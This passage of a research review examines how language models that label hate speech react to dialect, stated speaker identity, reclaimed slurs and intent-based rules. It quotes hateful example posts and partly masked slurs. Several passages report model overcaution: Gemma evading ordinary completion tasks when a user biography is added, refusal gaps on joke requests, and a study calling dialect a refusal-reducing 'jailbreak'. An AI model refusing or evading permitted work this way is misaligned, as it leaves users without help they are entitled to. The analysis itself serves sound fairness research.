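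Malik and colleagues also measured how much the flipped posts overlapped between ethnicities, dividing the number that flipped under both by the number that flipped under either. The overlap was larger when the prompt named the speaker's ethnicity than when the post was in dialect. They take high overlap to mean that certain posts are prone to flip regardless of the ethnicity. But a cause shared across ethnicities, such as the reporting phrase, would also produce high overlap.

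An experiment on a different task suggests how large the effect of the added sentence can be. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Google's Gemma-3-12B to complete 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics, with or without a short biography of the user, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". They counted the replies that evaded the task, for instance by asking for the full prompt. Gemma evaded the task 95 times without a biography and 630 times with the Black one. Their totals leave 848 evasions for the White and Singaporean biographies together, an average of 424 each. Most of the rise therefore came from adding any biography, and about 200 evasions came from the word "Black". Comparing only the Black biography with the plain prompt would have made the whole rise look like an effect of race.

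Haq and Saldías also wrote the instruction itself in African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak, or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Singlish reduced the evasions from 95 with the plain prompt to 16, but African American English did not reduce them (116). Haq and Saldías describe dialect as a "jailbreak" that nearly eliminates refusals, which is true in comparison with the biographies.

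### Dialect written by a language model

Malik and colleagues had no parallel texts in five dialects, so they had Llama-3-8B write them. Their prompt was poorly suited to preserving a post's meaning. It described every input as "a given hateful statement", although 2,400 of the 3,000 posts were harmless, and asked for "stereotypical speech patterns, mannerisms, and references", even offensive ones. One of its worked examples also added content, changing a plan to make dinner into a plan to make spicy meatballs.

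In the paper's own illustration, Llama-3-8B labelled the original post, "I wanna shoot these kid like a good American", hateful. It labelled the British version harmless. In that version the speaker is "proper gutted" about the young and thinks a "British bashing" would sort them out, with no mention of shooting children or of being American. The change in label counts as evidence of brittleness, but the two texts say different things. The Indian and Jamaican versions still mention shooting, and the model labelled both hateful.

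In a more troubling example, Llama-3-8B changed its label to hateful for the African-American version of "I would put it back in after the procedure." In that version, the speaker adds only that there is no time for mess and the thing must be fixed properly. Neither version attacks anyone, so the change is unwarranted.

The authors checked random samples of the rewritten posts and agreed that the dialect was representative and the meaning was intact. They do not give the sample sizes, and they instructed the reviewers to expect additions.

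In 372 of the 15,000 cases, Llama-3-8B refused and returned a sentence such as "I cannot generate content that is discriminatory and offensive". Malik and colleagues do not say whether they removed these before counting flips. If they kept them, a classifier would probably label the refusal harmless, which would count as a flip if the refused post was hateful. The refusals average 74 per dialect and GPT-4-turbo's dialect flips average 288, so in the worst case about a quarter of GPT-4-turbo's flips come from refusals rather than dialect.

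Larger models reduce flips from named speakers much more than flips from dialect. From Llama-3-8B to Llama-3-70B, the average flip rate fell from 18% to 3% for named speakers, but only from 14% to 11% for dialect. A better model should ignore an irrelevant phrase but respond to a rewrite that removes a threat, so some of the flips that remain in the strongest models may be correct. GPT-4-turbo made about 30 errors on the plain posts, so at most about 30 of its 322 flips in Indian dialect can have corrected a mistake. The other 290 or so are new errors only if the human label for the original post still fits the rewritten one.

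Machine-written dialect can also be offensive in itself. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 228 Black Americans to rate continuations of interviews and tweets, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The raters scored whether the text sounded like someone mocking the way some Black Americans speak, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Human tweets scored −0.79, while tweets by Llama-3-70B scored 0.14, a slight agreement. Tweets by the other two models, GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral, did not differ significantly from the human tweets on this question, and none of the three models differed significantly from humans on interviews. Sandoval and colleagues gave their models authentic examples of African American English. Malik and colleagues used a smaller Llama and asked it for stereotypes, so their texts were probably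 closer to mockery. If a classifier labels such a text "hateful", the caricature could be the reason.

### Which way the labels moved

The direction of a label flip matters more to the people affected than the number of flips. Malik and colleagues' descriptions of the direction seem to conflict. They write in the introduction that more flips occurred among inputs that were originally non-hateful, but in the results that non-hateful labels mostly stayed the same in GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3-70B, while hateful labels changed to harmless in most models.

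Both statements could be true if one is about the number of flips and the other about the rate, because there are four times as many harmless posts as hateful ones. For example, if 20% of the hateful posts and 6% of the harmless ones flipped, 120 labels would change from hateful to harmless and 144 from harmless to hateful. The paper does not give this explanation.

The accuracy, precision and recall reported for Llama-3-8B are slightly inconsistent, but any two of them imply that it labelled between 500 and 640 of the posts without added context hateful. Naming an African-American speaker flipped 721 labels, so even if every hateful label flipped, at least 80 labels must have changed from harmless to hateful. The larger models flipped so few labels that all the changes could have gone in either direction.

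Malik and colleagues also report that harmless posts were more likely to be relabeled hateful with an African-American or Jamaican marker than with the others, while hateful posts were more often relabeled harmless in British, Indian and Singaporean dialect. If that holds, moderation based on these labels would remove more harmless posts by African-American and Jamaican speakers and leave up more hateful posts in the other three dialects. The dialect results are open to the objection that the rewrites changed the content, since turning a shooting into a bashing also makes a hateful post look milder.

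### Dialect on newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on recent models. Between January and March 2026, Törnberg tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 20 pairs of short messages that expressed confrontation or frustration. Each pair had one message in standard American English and one in African American English. Törnberg created the African American English versions by applying nine documented grammatical features, such as dropping "is" before an adjective or using "ain't" for negation, without changing the content.

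On average, the models called a message toxic 9.1 percentage points more often when the same meaning was expressed in African American English. The rate was higher in 18 of the 19 models. This supports the direction of the effect that Malik and colleagues report for harmless posts with African-American markers. Other judgements changed much more, with the share of texts that the models called professional in tone falling by 77 points.

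In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in short self-introductions, such as "Hi, I'm Darnell" or "Hi, I'm Scott". Black names raised the share of people the models called aggressive by 1.2 points. Dialect again had a larger effect than a stated cue, although a name is a weaker cue than an outright statement of ethnicity, and the models were judging aggression rather than toxicity.

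Neither experiment measured hate speech. An angry message to a colleague can be toxic without attacking anyone's race or religion, so a model might call the dialect version more toxic and still label both versions "not hateful". There were also only 20 pairs, and the models received them in batches of ten that mixed the two varieties. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models linked tweets in African American English to more negative traits, and the gap grew when they judged a tweet in each variety side by side. The effect may therefore be smaller than Törnberg measured when a model labels one post at a time.

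In the same experiments, telling the model which dialect it was reading made the bias worse for some traits. By contrast, in a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, summarised in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), annotators who learned a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. A platform therefore can't assume that a note about dialect will make a model more lenient, even if it makes people more lenient.

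*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), an audit of safety filters for image generators, includes two checks that Malik and colleagues lacked. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to translate 4,616 image requests, about half of them harmful, into five varieties of English: African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican. To test whether the translations kept the original meaning, they used a different model to translate each one back into standard English and compared the result with the original on toxicity and content. The differences were negligible.

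Their other check tested whether filters make errors on any unusual text. They inserted random typos into the standard requests until an embedding model (software that turns text into numbers so that similar texts lie close together) placed the misspelled version as far from the original as the dialect version was. If typos caused as many errors as dialect, the dialect itself would not be the problem.

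An open-source classifier wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless requests in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Matched typos changed its rate by less than half a percentage point, so the increases came from the dialects. Its rate did not change in Indian English and fell to 8% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service instead missed harmful requests, catching 30.0% of them in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. It hardly ever flagged a harmless request in any of the three. Typos alone lowered its catch rate by more than half as much as Jamaican English did.

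None of these filters is a general-purpose model that follows a prompt, and most of the harmful requests were not hate speech. But the method can be applied directly to prompted hate-speech classifiers, and the results are evidence against any claim that dialect always makes a classifier harsher. The kind of error a dialect speaker faces depends on the filter and the dialect.

An older test with prompted models found smaller differences. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) used software that applies grammatical rules to produce ten English dialects, and had three small models rate the toxicity of each version. On average, accuracy differed between a dialect and standard English by 2 to 4 points. The paper did not report how many labels flipped, and flips in opposite directions can leave accuracy unchanged.

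### Naming the speaker of a joke

The missing control for named speakers does exist in a study of humour. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, asked five models for jokes such as a one-liner "from a [speaker] that mocks a [target]'s appearance", and filled the slots with 33 identities. They measured how often the models refused, not whether the models labelled a text hateful. To isolate the speaker's effect they also sent requests that named only the target:

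speaker effect = refusal rate with speaker and target named − refusal rate with only the target named

Describing the speaker raised refusals in some cases and lowered them in others. Identifying the speaker as White raised DeepSeek's refusals of jokes about Hispanic people by 16 points, and identifying the speaker as straight raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals of jokes about bisexual people by 20 points. Identifying the speaker as blind or as a janitor lowered refusals by about 15 points on average.

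Swapping the speaker and the target had larger effects. GPT-4o refused a White speaker's joke about a Black target 44 points more often than the reverse, and for a wealthy speaker's joke about a poor target the gap was 59 points. Kim, Son and colleagues argue that a malicious request deserves a refusal in either direction, though some people would defend the gaps because they think mocking people with less power does more harm. Grok 4 had a gap of only 4 points between rich and poor speakers, but 25 points between White and Black speakers.

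Another of their experiments comes closer to classification. It put the same joke in the frame "[Speaker] says to [Listener]" with different speakers and listeners, then asked the models whether the speaker's intention was benign, malicious or uncertain. Every prompt contained reported speech, so that framing cannot explain differences in the answers. None of the 400 jokes mentioned an identity. When an able-bodied person told them to a disabled person, the models called the intention malicious 46% of the time, compared with 21% when the roles were reversed. They seldom answered "uncertain", though the evidence would usually have justified it.

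The gap between the two directions grew when the jokes were about a group neither person belonged to. The models judged jokes about Chinese people malicious 73% of the time when a White speaker told them to a Black listener, and 44% of the time when a Black speaker told them to a White listener. If a definition of hate speech requires malevolent intent, a model that infers intent from the speaker's race could apply it faithfully and still label the same joke differently for different speakers.

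## Reclaimed slurs: when the speaker's group should matter

A speaker's ethnicity is irrelevant to most posts, so a label that changes with it is usually wrong. Reclaimed slurs are the main exception. *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (Díaz, Amironesei et al., 2022) argues that offensiveness depends on the relations between the people involved. It uses examples from the queer community, where offensive speech can be a way to resist oppressive norms. If this is right, a classifier should sometimes give the same sentence different labels depending on who wrote it. To test whether models do this, researchers first need to identify those sentences, and the obvious people to ask are members of the groups the slurs target.

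### What members of the groups say

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, April 2026) reports how 21 people labelled 300 posts, mostly from Twitter and an older hate-speech dataset. A third of the posts contained the n-word, a third the f-word (a slur for gay men) and a third the b-word. Each annotator belonged to a community that has reclaimed one of these slurs and labelled all 100 posts that contained it. The researchers recruited them through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for people who work in AI.

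Six people labelled the f-word posts, six the n-word posts and nine the b-word posts. One passage of the paper swaps the figures for the f-word and the b-word, but the label counts in its appendix confirm the figures given here, with 900 answers per question for the b-word and 600 for each of the other two.

The annotators saw only the text and answered seven questions about it. They said whether the use was derogatory, whom the slur was aimed at and in what context it appeared, with the option of adding a second context. They also said whether the slur would express pride, closeness or neither if the author was in-group, meaning a member of the group the word refers to. Finally, they said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech if the author was in-group, and whether they would if the author was out-group.

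To measure agreement, Chance and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when people disagree more often than chance would predict, but it can handle any number of annotators and missing answers. For the n-word, 276 of the 600 answers called the use derogatory, so two answers drawn at random would differ about 50% of the time. Alpha for that question was 0.19, which means two people judging the same post differed about 40% of the time.

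| | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Alpha: is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Alpha: is it reclaimed, yes or no? | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Alpha: report it if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Alpha: report it if the author is out-group? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Alpha, average of all seven questions | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Answers in favour of reporting, in-group author | 29% | 41% | 24% |
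| Answers in favour of reporting, out-group author | 56% | 56% | 54% |

Chance and colleagues cite 0.80 as the threshold for high agreement, but none of their questions scored above 0.33. All the annotators agreed on pride, closeness or neither for only 3% to 7% of the posts, and their answer was almost always "neither".

Across the three slurs, the annotators wanted 32% of the posts reported if the author was in-group and 56% if the author was not. A cue about the speaker's group should therefore change some labels, but the annotators rarely agreed on which ones.

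When an out-group author used the n-word, the six annotators disagreed slightly more often than expected by chance. That can happen when people apply a general rule instead of judging each post. If three annotators would report every outsider who uses the word and the other three would report none, 9 of the 15 possible pairs would disagree on every post. That is 60% disagreement against an expected 50%, so alpha would be about −0.2. Chance and colleagues don't test this explanation, but both people they interviewed about the n-word thought only in-group members should use it.

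Annotators outside this group of 21 also disagree. In *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026), 165 native speakers, some of them LGBTQ+, judged whether 4,983 posts used LGBTQ-related terms in a reclaimed way, with five people judging each post. Alpha was 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English. Only the Italian and Spanish posts come with the posters' profile biographies. The biographies may have helped the annotators, but the posts also came from different collections, which could explain some of the difference.

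### Why they disagree

Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest several reasons, some to do with group membership and others with upbringing. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word, because it seemed to belong to gay men who are not trans. If a prompt described this person only as "LGBTQ+", a model could not tell that they were an outsider to the word. Both people interviewed about the b-word first knew it as an insult to women and encountered its reclaimed use later, at college or online. One said it is used more openly to attack women in several countries outside the United States.

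Sometimes the text lacked information. Two annotators gave opposite answers on a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment", because one recognised a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. An interviewee who had read several b-word posts without context said "this could be nothing or hate speech".

A context cue about the author can only resolve disagreement that comes from not knowing who the author is. If two people know exactly who wrote a post and still disagree about whether that person may use the f-slur, adding more information about the author to the prompt will not produce a single right label.

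Other posts could be judged from the text alone. "Smoking 20 f\*gs at once is insanity" uses a British word for cigarettes, and some of the b-word posts were about actual dogs. Perspective, Google's older toxicity tool, gave the cigarette post an "identity attack" score 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report it if the author was in-group. For "I'm a big black b\*tch and I love it!" the gap was 0.55.

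Chance and colleagues averaged such gaps over each slur's 100 posts, ignoring their direction. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 for in-group authors and 0.14 for out-group authors. Perspective scored the posts much as if outsiders had written all of them, and no n-word post got less than 0.40. The small out-group gap doesn't mean that Perspective picked the right posts, because the annotators didn't agree on which those were. A tool can get a small gap by giving every post a score close to the annotators' average. For the other two slurs, authorship made little difference to the gap (0.31 and 0.30 for the f-word, 0.18 and 0.22 for the b-word).

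### Nine systems on the same posts

Later in 2026, two of the same researchers ran nine systems on the 300 posts (Chance and Chang, 2026, *Policy Over Purpose*). Four were general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama 7B. Four were moderation systems: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. The last three are guard models, meaning models trained specifically to flag harmful content. The ninth was Perspective, which Google is withdrawing. The general-purpose models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the strongest current ones.

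Chance and Chang took the gold label from the question about reclamation. They merged pride and closeness into "reclaimed", treated "neither" as "derogatory" and used the majority answer, which made about 59% of the posts reclaimed. The general-purpose models chose between the two labels directly. Most of the moderation systems cannot do that, so Chance and Chang counted a flag from LlamaGuard or WildGuard, or a ShieldGemma score above 0.5, as "derogatory".

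Across all three slurs, the systems' kappa with the gold labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, it was negative for every system except Llama, which reached 0.04.

Chance and Chang expected general-purpose models to do better than moderation systems, on the theory that specialised training destroys a model's sensitivity to context. Their results don't support this. They compared the F1 score of each moderation system with that of a general-purpose model from the same family, using "reclaimed" as the positive class. ShieldGemma beat Gemma 2, GPT-4o narrowly beat Omni-Moderation, and LlamaGuard and Llama were 0.01 apart.

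WildGuard was the clear failure. It flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so its F1 was 0 and its accuracy 0.37. Its developers built it to judge requests to chatbots rather than tweets, which may be part of the reason. A platform that used it to moderate posts would still remove every reclaimed post in this test.

LlamaGuard's errors are harder to justify, because its published policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" based on their personal characteristics. A slur that expresses closeness does neither, yet LlamaGuard flagged reclaimed uses of the f-word and n-word at high rates, almost always as hate. Omni-Moderation made errors in both directions, giving many reclaimed posts high scores for hate or harassment and many derogatory b-word posts a hate score close to zero.

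### A longer prompt

Chance and Chang then gave the models a second prompt, which they describe as adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. The full text of the two prompts shows that more changed:

| | Baseline prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Role given to the model | Content moderation assistant | Expert in sociolinguistics and online communities |
| Author | Not mentioned | Assumed to belong to the community that reclaimed the word |
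| "Reclaimed" and "derogatory" | Not defined | Defined, with a note that in-group members can be derogatory to each other |
| Contexts such as quotation or sarcasm | Listed | Listed and defined |

F1 rose by at least 0.11 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, and fell for Llama and WildLlama. Gemma 2 improved most consistently, with corrections making up more than half of its label changes for each of the three slurs. Llama and WildLlama changed labels about as often, but most of their changes were errors. WildLlama was also asked to name the context in which each slur appeared, and its accuracy on that task fell from 0.28 to 0.05 because it gave the same three answers to everything. Chance and Chang did not test LlamaGuard and WildGuard with a second prompt because their output formats are fixed.

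The result for Omni-Moderation is hard to interpret because Chance and Chang describe it in one place as a service that returns only scores, and in another as a model that answers their prompts with a label and a written reason.

ShieldGemma's prompt is a hate-speech policy, and Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate it, without mentioning who wrote the post. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but not because the model had become better at telling reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. Its average estimate of the probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on reclaimed posts and by 0.06 on derogatory ones. Chance and Chang call this a uniform drop, which is not quite accurate, since it was about twice as large on reclaimed posts, where a drop was wanted. The results for individual slurs were worse. On the n-word, the probability fell by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and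 0.13 for derogatory ones. On the b-word, it fell by 0.02 and 0.05, so it fell more for derogatory posts.

A drop of 0.13 moves a post below the 0.5 threshold only if its score started between 0.5 and 0.63, so the gain in F1 came from borderline posts. Most posts in the set are reclaimed, so any general shift towards leniency was likely to help.

The same base rate makes the other gains look smaller. A program that answered "reclaimed" to every post would have an accuracy of 0.59 and an F1 of 0.74. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation, both with the longer prompt, had an accuracy above 0.59, and ShieldGemma's improved F1 was still lower than the program's, at 0.64.

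Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify their labels more than how they choose them. They base this partly on the wording of the models' reasons. With the longer prompt, words from the definition of reclaimed use also appeared in reasons for "derogatory" labels. "Reclamatory", which never ranked among the characteristic words under the baseline prompt, became the most characteristic word in reasons for labeling n-word posts derogatory. But a model that applies the definition correctly might well write that a use is "not reclamatory", and a word count would miss the "not". Chance and Chang explain the high rank of "positive" in reasons for derogatory labels this way, and the explanation applies equally well to "reclamatory".

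### What the baseline models were not told

The annotators answered the question about reclamation on the assumption that the author was in-group, but the baseline prompt did not mention the author. A model that labels an n-word post by an unknown writer derogatory may be making a sensible guess about a different question from the one the annotators answered. Some of the baseline "errors" therefore come from missing information, and changing the label is warranted when the longer prompt supplies it.

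It is therefore unclear whether GPT-4o improved because of the definitions, the assumed author, the expert role or some combination. This matters because a platform can easily add definitions to a prompt but often doesn't know who its users are. Chance and colleagues oppose trying to predict this because they consider it a form of surveillance.

Researchers could separate the two main explanations by comparing four prompts: the baseline alone, with the definitions, with the assumed author, and with both. Chance and Chang ran only the first and a version of the last, and they used only the in-group half of the human answers. A model that labeled every slur reclaimed whenever the prompt mentioned an in-group author would score well on their test. Detecting this would require also presenting the same posts as written by outsiders, and the April study already contains the annotators' views on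 reporting those.

A forced choice between two labels also leaves no room for uses that are both reclaimed and derogatory, or neither. On the n-word, annotators chose "neither" 161 times but called the use derogatory 276 times, so at least 115 of the 600 answers treated a use as both. A post about cigarettes is neither reclaimed nor derogatory. Chance and Chang acknowledge that two labels miss distinctions that matter to the people concerned.

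### How well any system could have done

Even with the right prompt, no system could have matched the gold labels closely, because a majority vote among people who disagree is partly a matter of chance. Another panel drawn from the same community would have produced different majorities. The Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from psychological testing, estimates the reliability of the average of k annotators from their alpha:

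reliability = k × alpha / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha)

For the yes-or-no answers on reclamation, this gives a reliability of 0.39 for the f-word (six annotators, alpha 0.096) and 0.71 for the b-word (nine annotators, alpha 0.211). Reliability is effectively zero for the n-word, where alpha is slightly negative.

Now take an ideal system that knows exactly what share of the whole community would call each post reclaimed. Its correlation r with the panel's average can't be expected to exceed the square root of the reliability, which is 0.62 for the f-word and 0.84 for the b-word. Reducing both to yes-or-no labels loses more information. If the underlying values follow a normal distribution and the cut is in the middle, then

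kappa = (2 / π) × arcsin(r)

and the best kappa to expect is about 0.4 for the f-word, 0.6 for the b-word and 0 for the n-word. These are rough estimates, since panels of six can tie and the b-word answers were not evenly split. But they change what the results mean. A kappa of 0.30 is a fair way from the ceiling, though not as far as it would be from 1. On the n-word, an ideal system would have scored about as badly as the real ones.

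Chance and Chang conclude that all the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. The kappas for the n-word can't support that conclusion, because they would be near zero in any case. Evidence that doesn't rely on the majority labels is more convincing. Perspective scored every n-word post at least 0.40, while the annotators wanted only 24% of them reported if the author was in-group. That mismatch in overall severity doesn't depend on which posts make up the 24%.

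Disagreement also limits the remedy that Chance and Chang propose, which is to send such posts to human reviewers. If a single in-group reviewer decides whether an n-word post is reclaimed, the April data suggest that a second reviewer would agree no more often than chance. The outcome would then depend on which reviewer got the case. A panel would help with the b-word, where reviewers share a view, but adding reviewers can't create a shared view where alpha is zero.

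### An earlier test that changed only the author

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison that the 2026 audit lacks. They took tweets by non-binary users that contained a slur and that an automatic classifier had rated as highly toxic, removed the slur to make 109 templates, and filled each template with each of eight LGBTQ slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators, two per item, judged whether each resulting post was harmful if its author was in-group and if its author was out-group.

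They called 15.5% of the posts harmful when the author was in-group and 82.4% when the author was out-group, a much larger difference than in the 2026 data. They also agreed far more, with a kappa of 0.80 for in-group authors and 0.60 for out-group ones.

Much of this follows from the definition of harm the researchers gave the annotators. Nine of its eleven criteria, such as those on attacking a minority or using a slur pejoratively, apply only to out-group authors. An in-group post counts as harmful only if it makes someone reasonably fear injury or defends an oppressive system. Dorn and colleagues also removed 88 items on which the two annotators gave opposite answers. The high kappa therefore shows mostly that people can apply a written rule consistently, whereas Chance and colleagues asked their annotators for personal reactions. This contrast suggests that a platform's reviewers may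 agree much more once the platform has decided on a rule about authorship, even if the community has not settled on one.

Dorn and colleagues gave the same definition to GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 13B and Mistral 7B. One version of the prompt did not mention the post's author, and another added this sentence before the post: "An ingroup member wrote the following post." Nothing else changed, so any difference in the labels comes from the speaker cue.

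By their main measure, F1, the cue appears to help very little. For posts by in-group authors, no model scored above 0.36 without it or 0.39 with it. But F1 rises with the share of harmful posts. At the annotators' rates, flagging every post would give an F1 of about 0.27 for in-group authors and 0.90 for out-group ones, so the gap between the two groups comes largely from their different shares of harmful posts.

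A better view comes from the 464 posts in which the wording itself shows that the author is in-group, for instance by saying "some of us" about the people the slur names. The reported recalls for these posts are all multiples of one fifteenth, which implies that only about 15 of them were harmful. The precision figures then allow an estimate of how many harmless posts each model flagged:

| Model | Harmless posts flagged, no author given | Harmless posts flagged, in-group author given | Harmful posts caught, no author given | Harmful posts caught, in-group author given |
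|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59% | 35% | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 45% | 45% | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 11% | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

The percentages are approximate because the paper rounds precision to two decimals, but adding one sentence about the author removed about two fifths of GPT-3.5's false positives and more than half of Mistral's. GPT-3.5's F1 on the same posts rose only from 0.10 to 0.13. The definition in the prompt justifies these changes, but they were incomplete, because GPT-3.5 still flagged a third of the harmless posts even when informed in the prompt that most of the criteria for harm did not apply to the author.

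GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 also found more of the harmful posts when the prompt identified the author as an outsider. F1 for out-group authors rose from 0.72 to 0.81 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.65 to 0.82 for LLaMA 2. Identifying the author as an insider had little effect on LLaMA 2.

When the prompt gave no information about the author, the models relied heavily on the particular slur. Which of the eight slurs filled the gap explained at least 19% of the variance in each model's harm scores, but no more than 5% in the human labels. The models' share fell when the prompt named the author's group, and fell further when it also included four worked examples with explanations. Those examples raised F1 for in-group authors to 0.47 for GPT-3.5 and 0.53 for LLaMA 2, but a prompt that contains them is no longer zero-shot. Draetta, Ferrando and colleagues tried zero-shot prompts on reclaimed Italian slurs in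 *ReCLAIM Project* (2024) and also found the task difficult.

All three models that Dorn and colleagues tested are now several generations old, and a current model would probably follow the definition more closely. Anyone repeating the experiment would also need to check whether the in-group cue makes a model miss more harmful posts. With the cue, Mistral flagged far fewer harmless posts, but it missed 9 of the 15 harmful ones, up from 4 without it. Like ShieldGemma with its amended policy, it had become more lenient towards harmful and harmless posts alike.

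## Asking the model to judge by the author's intent

A speaker's group matters for a reclaimed slur because it is evidence of what the speaker means. A prompt can also address intent directly, either by telling the model to flag a post only if the author intends harm, which the model must infer from the text, or by stating the author's intent as context. Intent is one of the six parts of the Rabat test, and Meta's exemptions for slurs also depend on it. Researchers have tested models on inferring intent, but have hardly tested them with the intent stated in the prompt.

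### Three rules for the same post

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, had four models judge the same posts under three separate rules:

- Wording: a post is unsafe if sensitive expressions in it are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. Mild or passing ones are allowed.
- Intent: a post is unsafe if its author personally expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour, or pressures others into it.
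- Actionable detail: a post is unsafe if it gives instructions or details that a reader could imitate.

Each prompt contained only one rule. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 7B, all at temperature 0. The posts came from four moderation datasets, including 20,000 from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people rated for toxicity.

None of the datasets has separate labels for the three rules, so Zhang and colleagues constructed them. GPT-4.1, which was not one of the tested models, scored every post from 0 to 10 on six features without seeing the rules:

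- f1: how strong the sensitive or offensive words are
- f2: how far the post concerns harm
- f3: how far the author supports, encourages or wants the thing described
- f4: how far the text sets out steps or methods
- f5: how vivid and concrete the details are
- f6: how far the author criticises, questions or neutrally reports the thing described

Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels. A post is unsafe if:

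```
wording:  f1 > 2
intent:   f2 > 3  and  f3 > 3  and  f3 − f6 > 2
detail:   f2 > 3  and  (f4 > 4  or  f5 > 4)
```

The intent formula subtracts f6 to account for authors who describe something harmful in order to report or condemn it. These authors have a high f6, which cancels out part of f3.

One commenter claims that Canada has never had a less successful group of immigrants than Somalis, links them to violent crime and asks why anyone would want more of them. GPT-4.1 gave the comment 8 for harm (f2), 4 for support (f3) and 0 for distance (f6). Because harm and support are both above 3, and support exceeds distance by more than 2, the formula labels the comment unsafe by intent. At least one of the four models had labelled it safe.

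### Too many flags for wording, too few for intent

On Civil Comments, the models' answers compared with these labels as follows:

| Model | Recall, wording | Accuracy, wording | Recall, intent | Accuracy, intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

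The two strongest models found the fewest comments with hostile intent, although their accuracy on intent was above 0.9. Gemini missed three quarters of these comments but was wrong on only 8% of all comments, so the hostile ones make up at most about 11% of the set. Labeling every comment safe would therefore give an accuracy of at least 0.89. Qwen had higher recall, but it wrongly flagged about a fifth of all comments as having hostile intent.

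When the models judged wording, their errors were mostly false flags instead. Gemini mislabelled 43% of comments. Missed cases made up at most 9% of the whole set, so it wrongly flagged at least a third. Its prompt allowed mild and passing expressions. At least one model flagged the harmless post "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day" for its wording.

A model that ignored the rule and answered from a general impression of the post could still get a fair score on each rule separately. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues took two rules at a time and counted a post as correct only if the model got both labels right:

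same-label pair accuracy = posts with both labels right / posts where the two rules agree

different-label pair accuracy = posts with both labels right / posts where the two rules disagree

A model that always gave the same answer under both rules would score 0 on the second measure. For wording and intent on Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 and Gemini 0.72, so both were clearly responding to the rule. Judging by the accuracy figures, most comments whose label differs between the two rules contain strong language but no hostile intent, so both models usually flagged such comments under the wording rule and cleared them under the intent rule. Their same-label scores were lower, at 0.46 and 0.39, mostly because they flagged harmless comments for their wording.

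For intent and actionable detail, GPT-5.2 and Gemini both scored 0.99 when the two rules agreed, but only 0.29 and 0.25 when they disagreed. Zhang and colleagues call this the clearest failure and suggest that models merge intent and detail into one judgement. The scores on Civil Comments have a simpler explanation. Very few comments contain instructions, so the rules disagree almost only on hostile comments without them, and a model that misses the hostility gets the pair wrong. Gemini's 0.25 equals its recall on intent and GPT-5.2's 0.29 is close to its recall, so the low scores mostly reflect the same comments the models missed on intent.

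The merging is easier to see in ToxicChat, a dataset of requests to chatbots. Llama flagged "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" for actionable detail, although the request contains no instructions. When the two rules called for different labels on a request in this dataset, Llama got both right only 6% of the time.

### How good the intent labels are

The label on the comment about Somalis depends on small differences in GPT-4.1's scores. If the model had scored support 3 instead of 4, or distance 2 instead of 0, the comment would have been labelled safe. Zhang and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds, which required more than 5 for harm and support and a gap of more than 3. Under these thresholds, the comment is safe, as are the other three posts they print as examples of hostile intent that models missed, so the models that labelled those posts safe would have been right.

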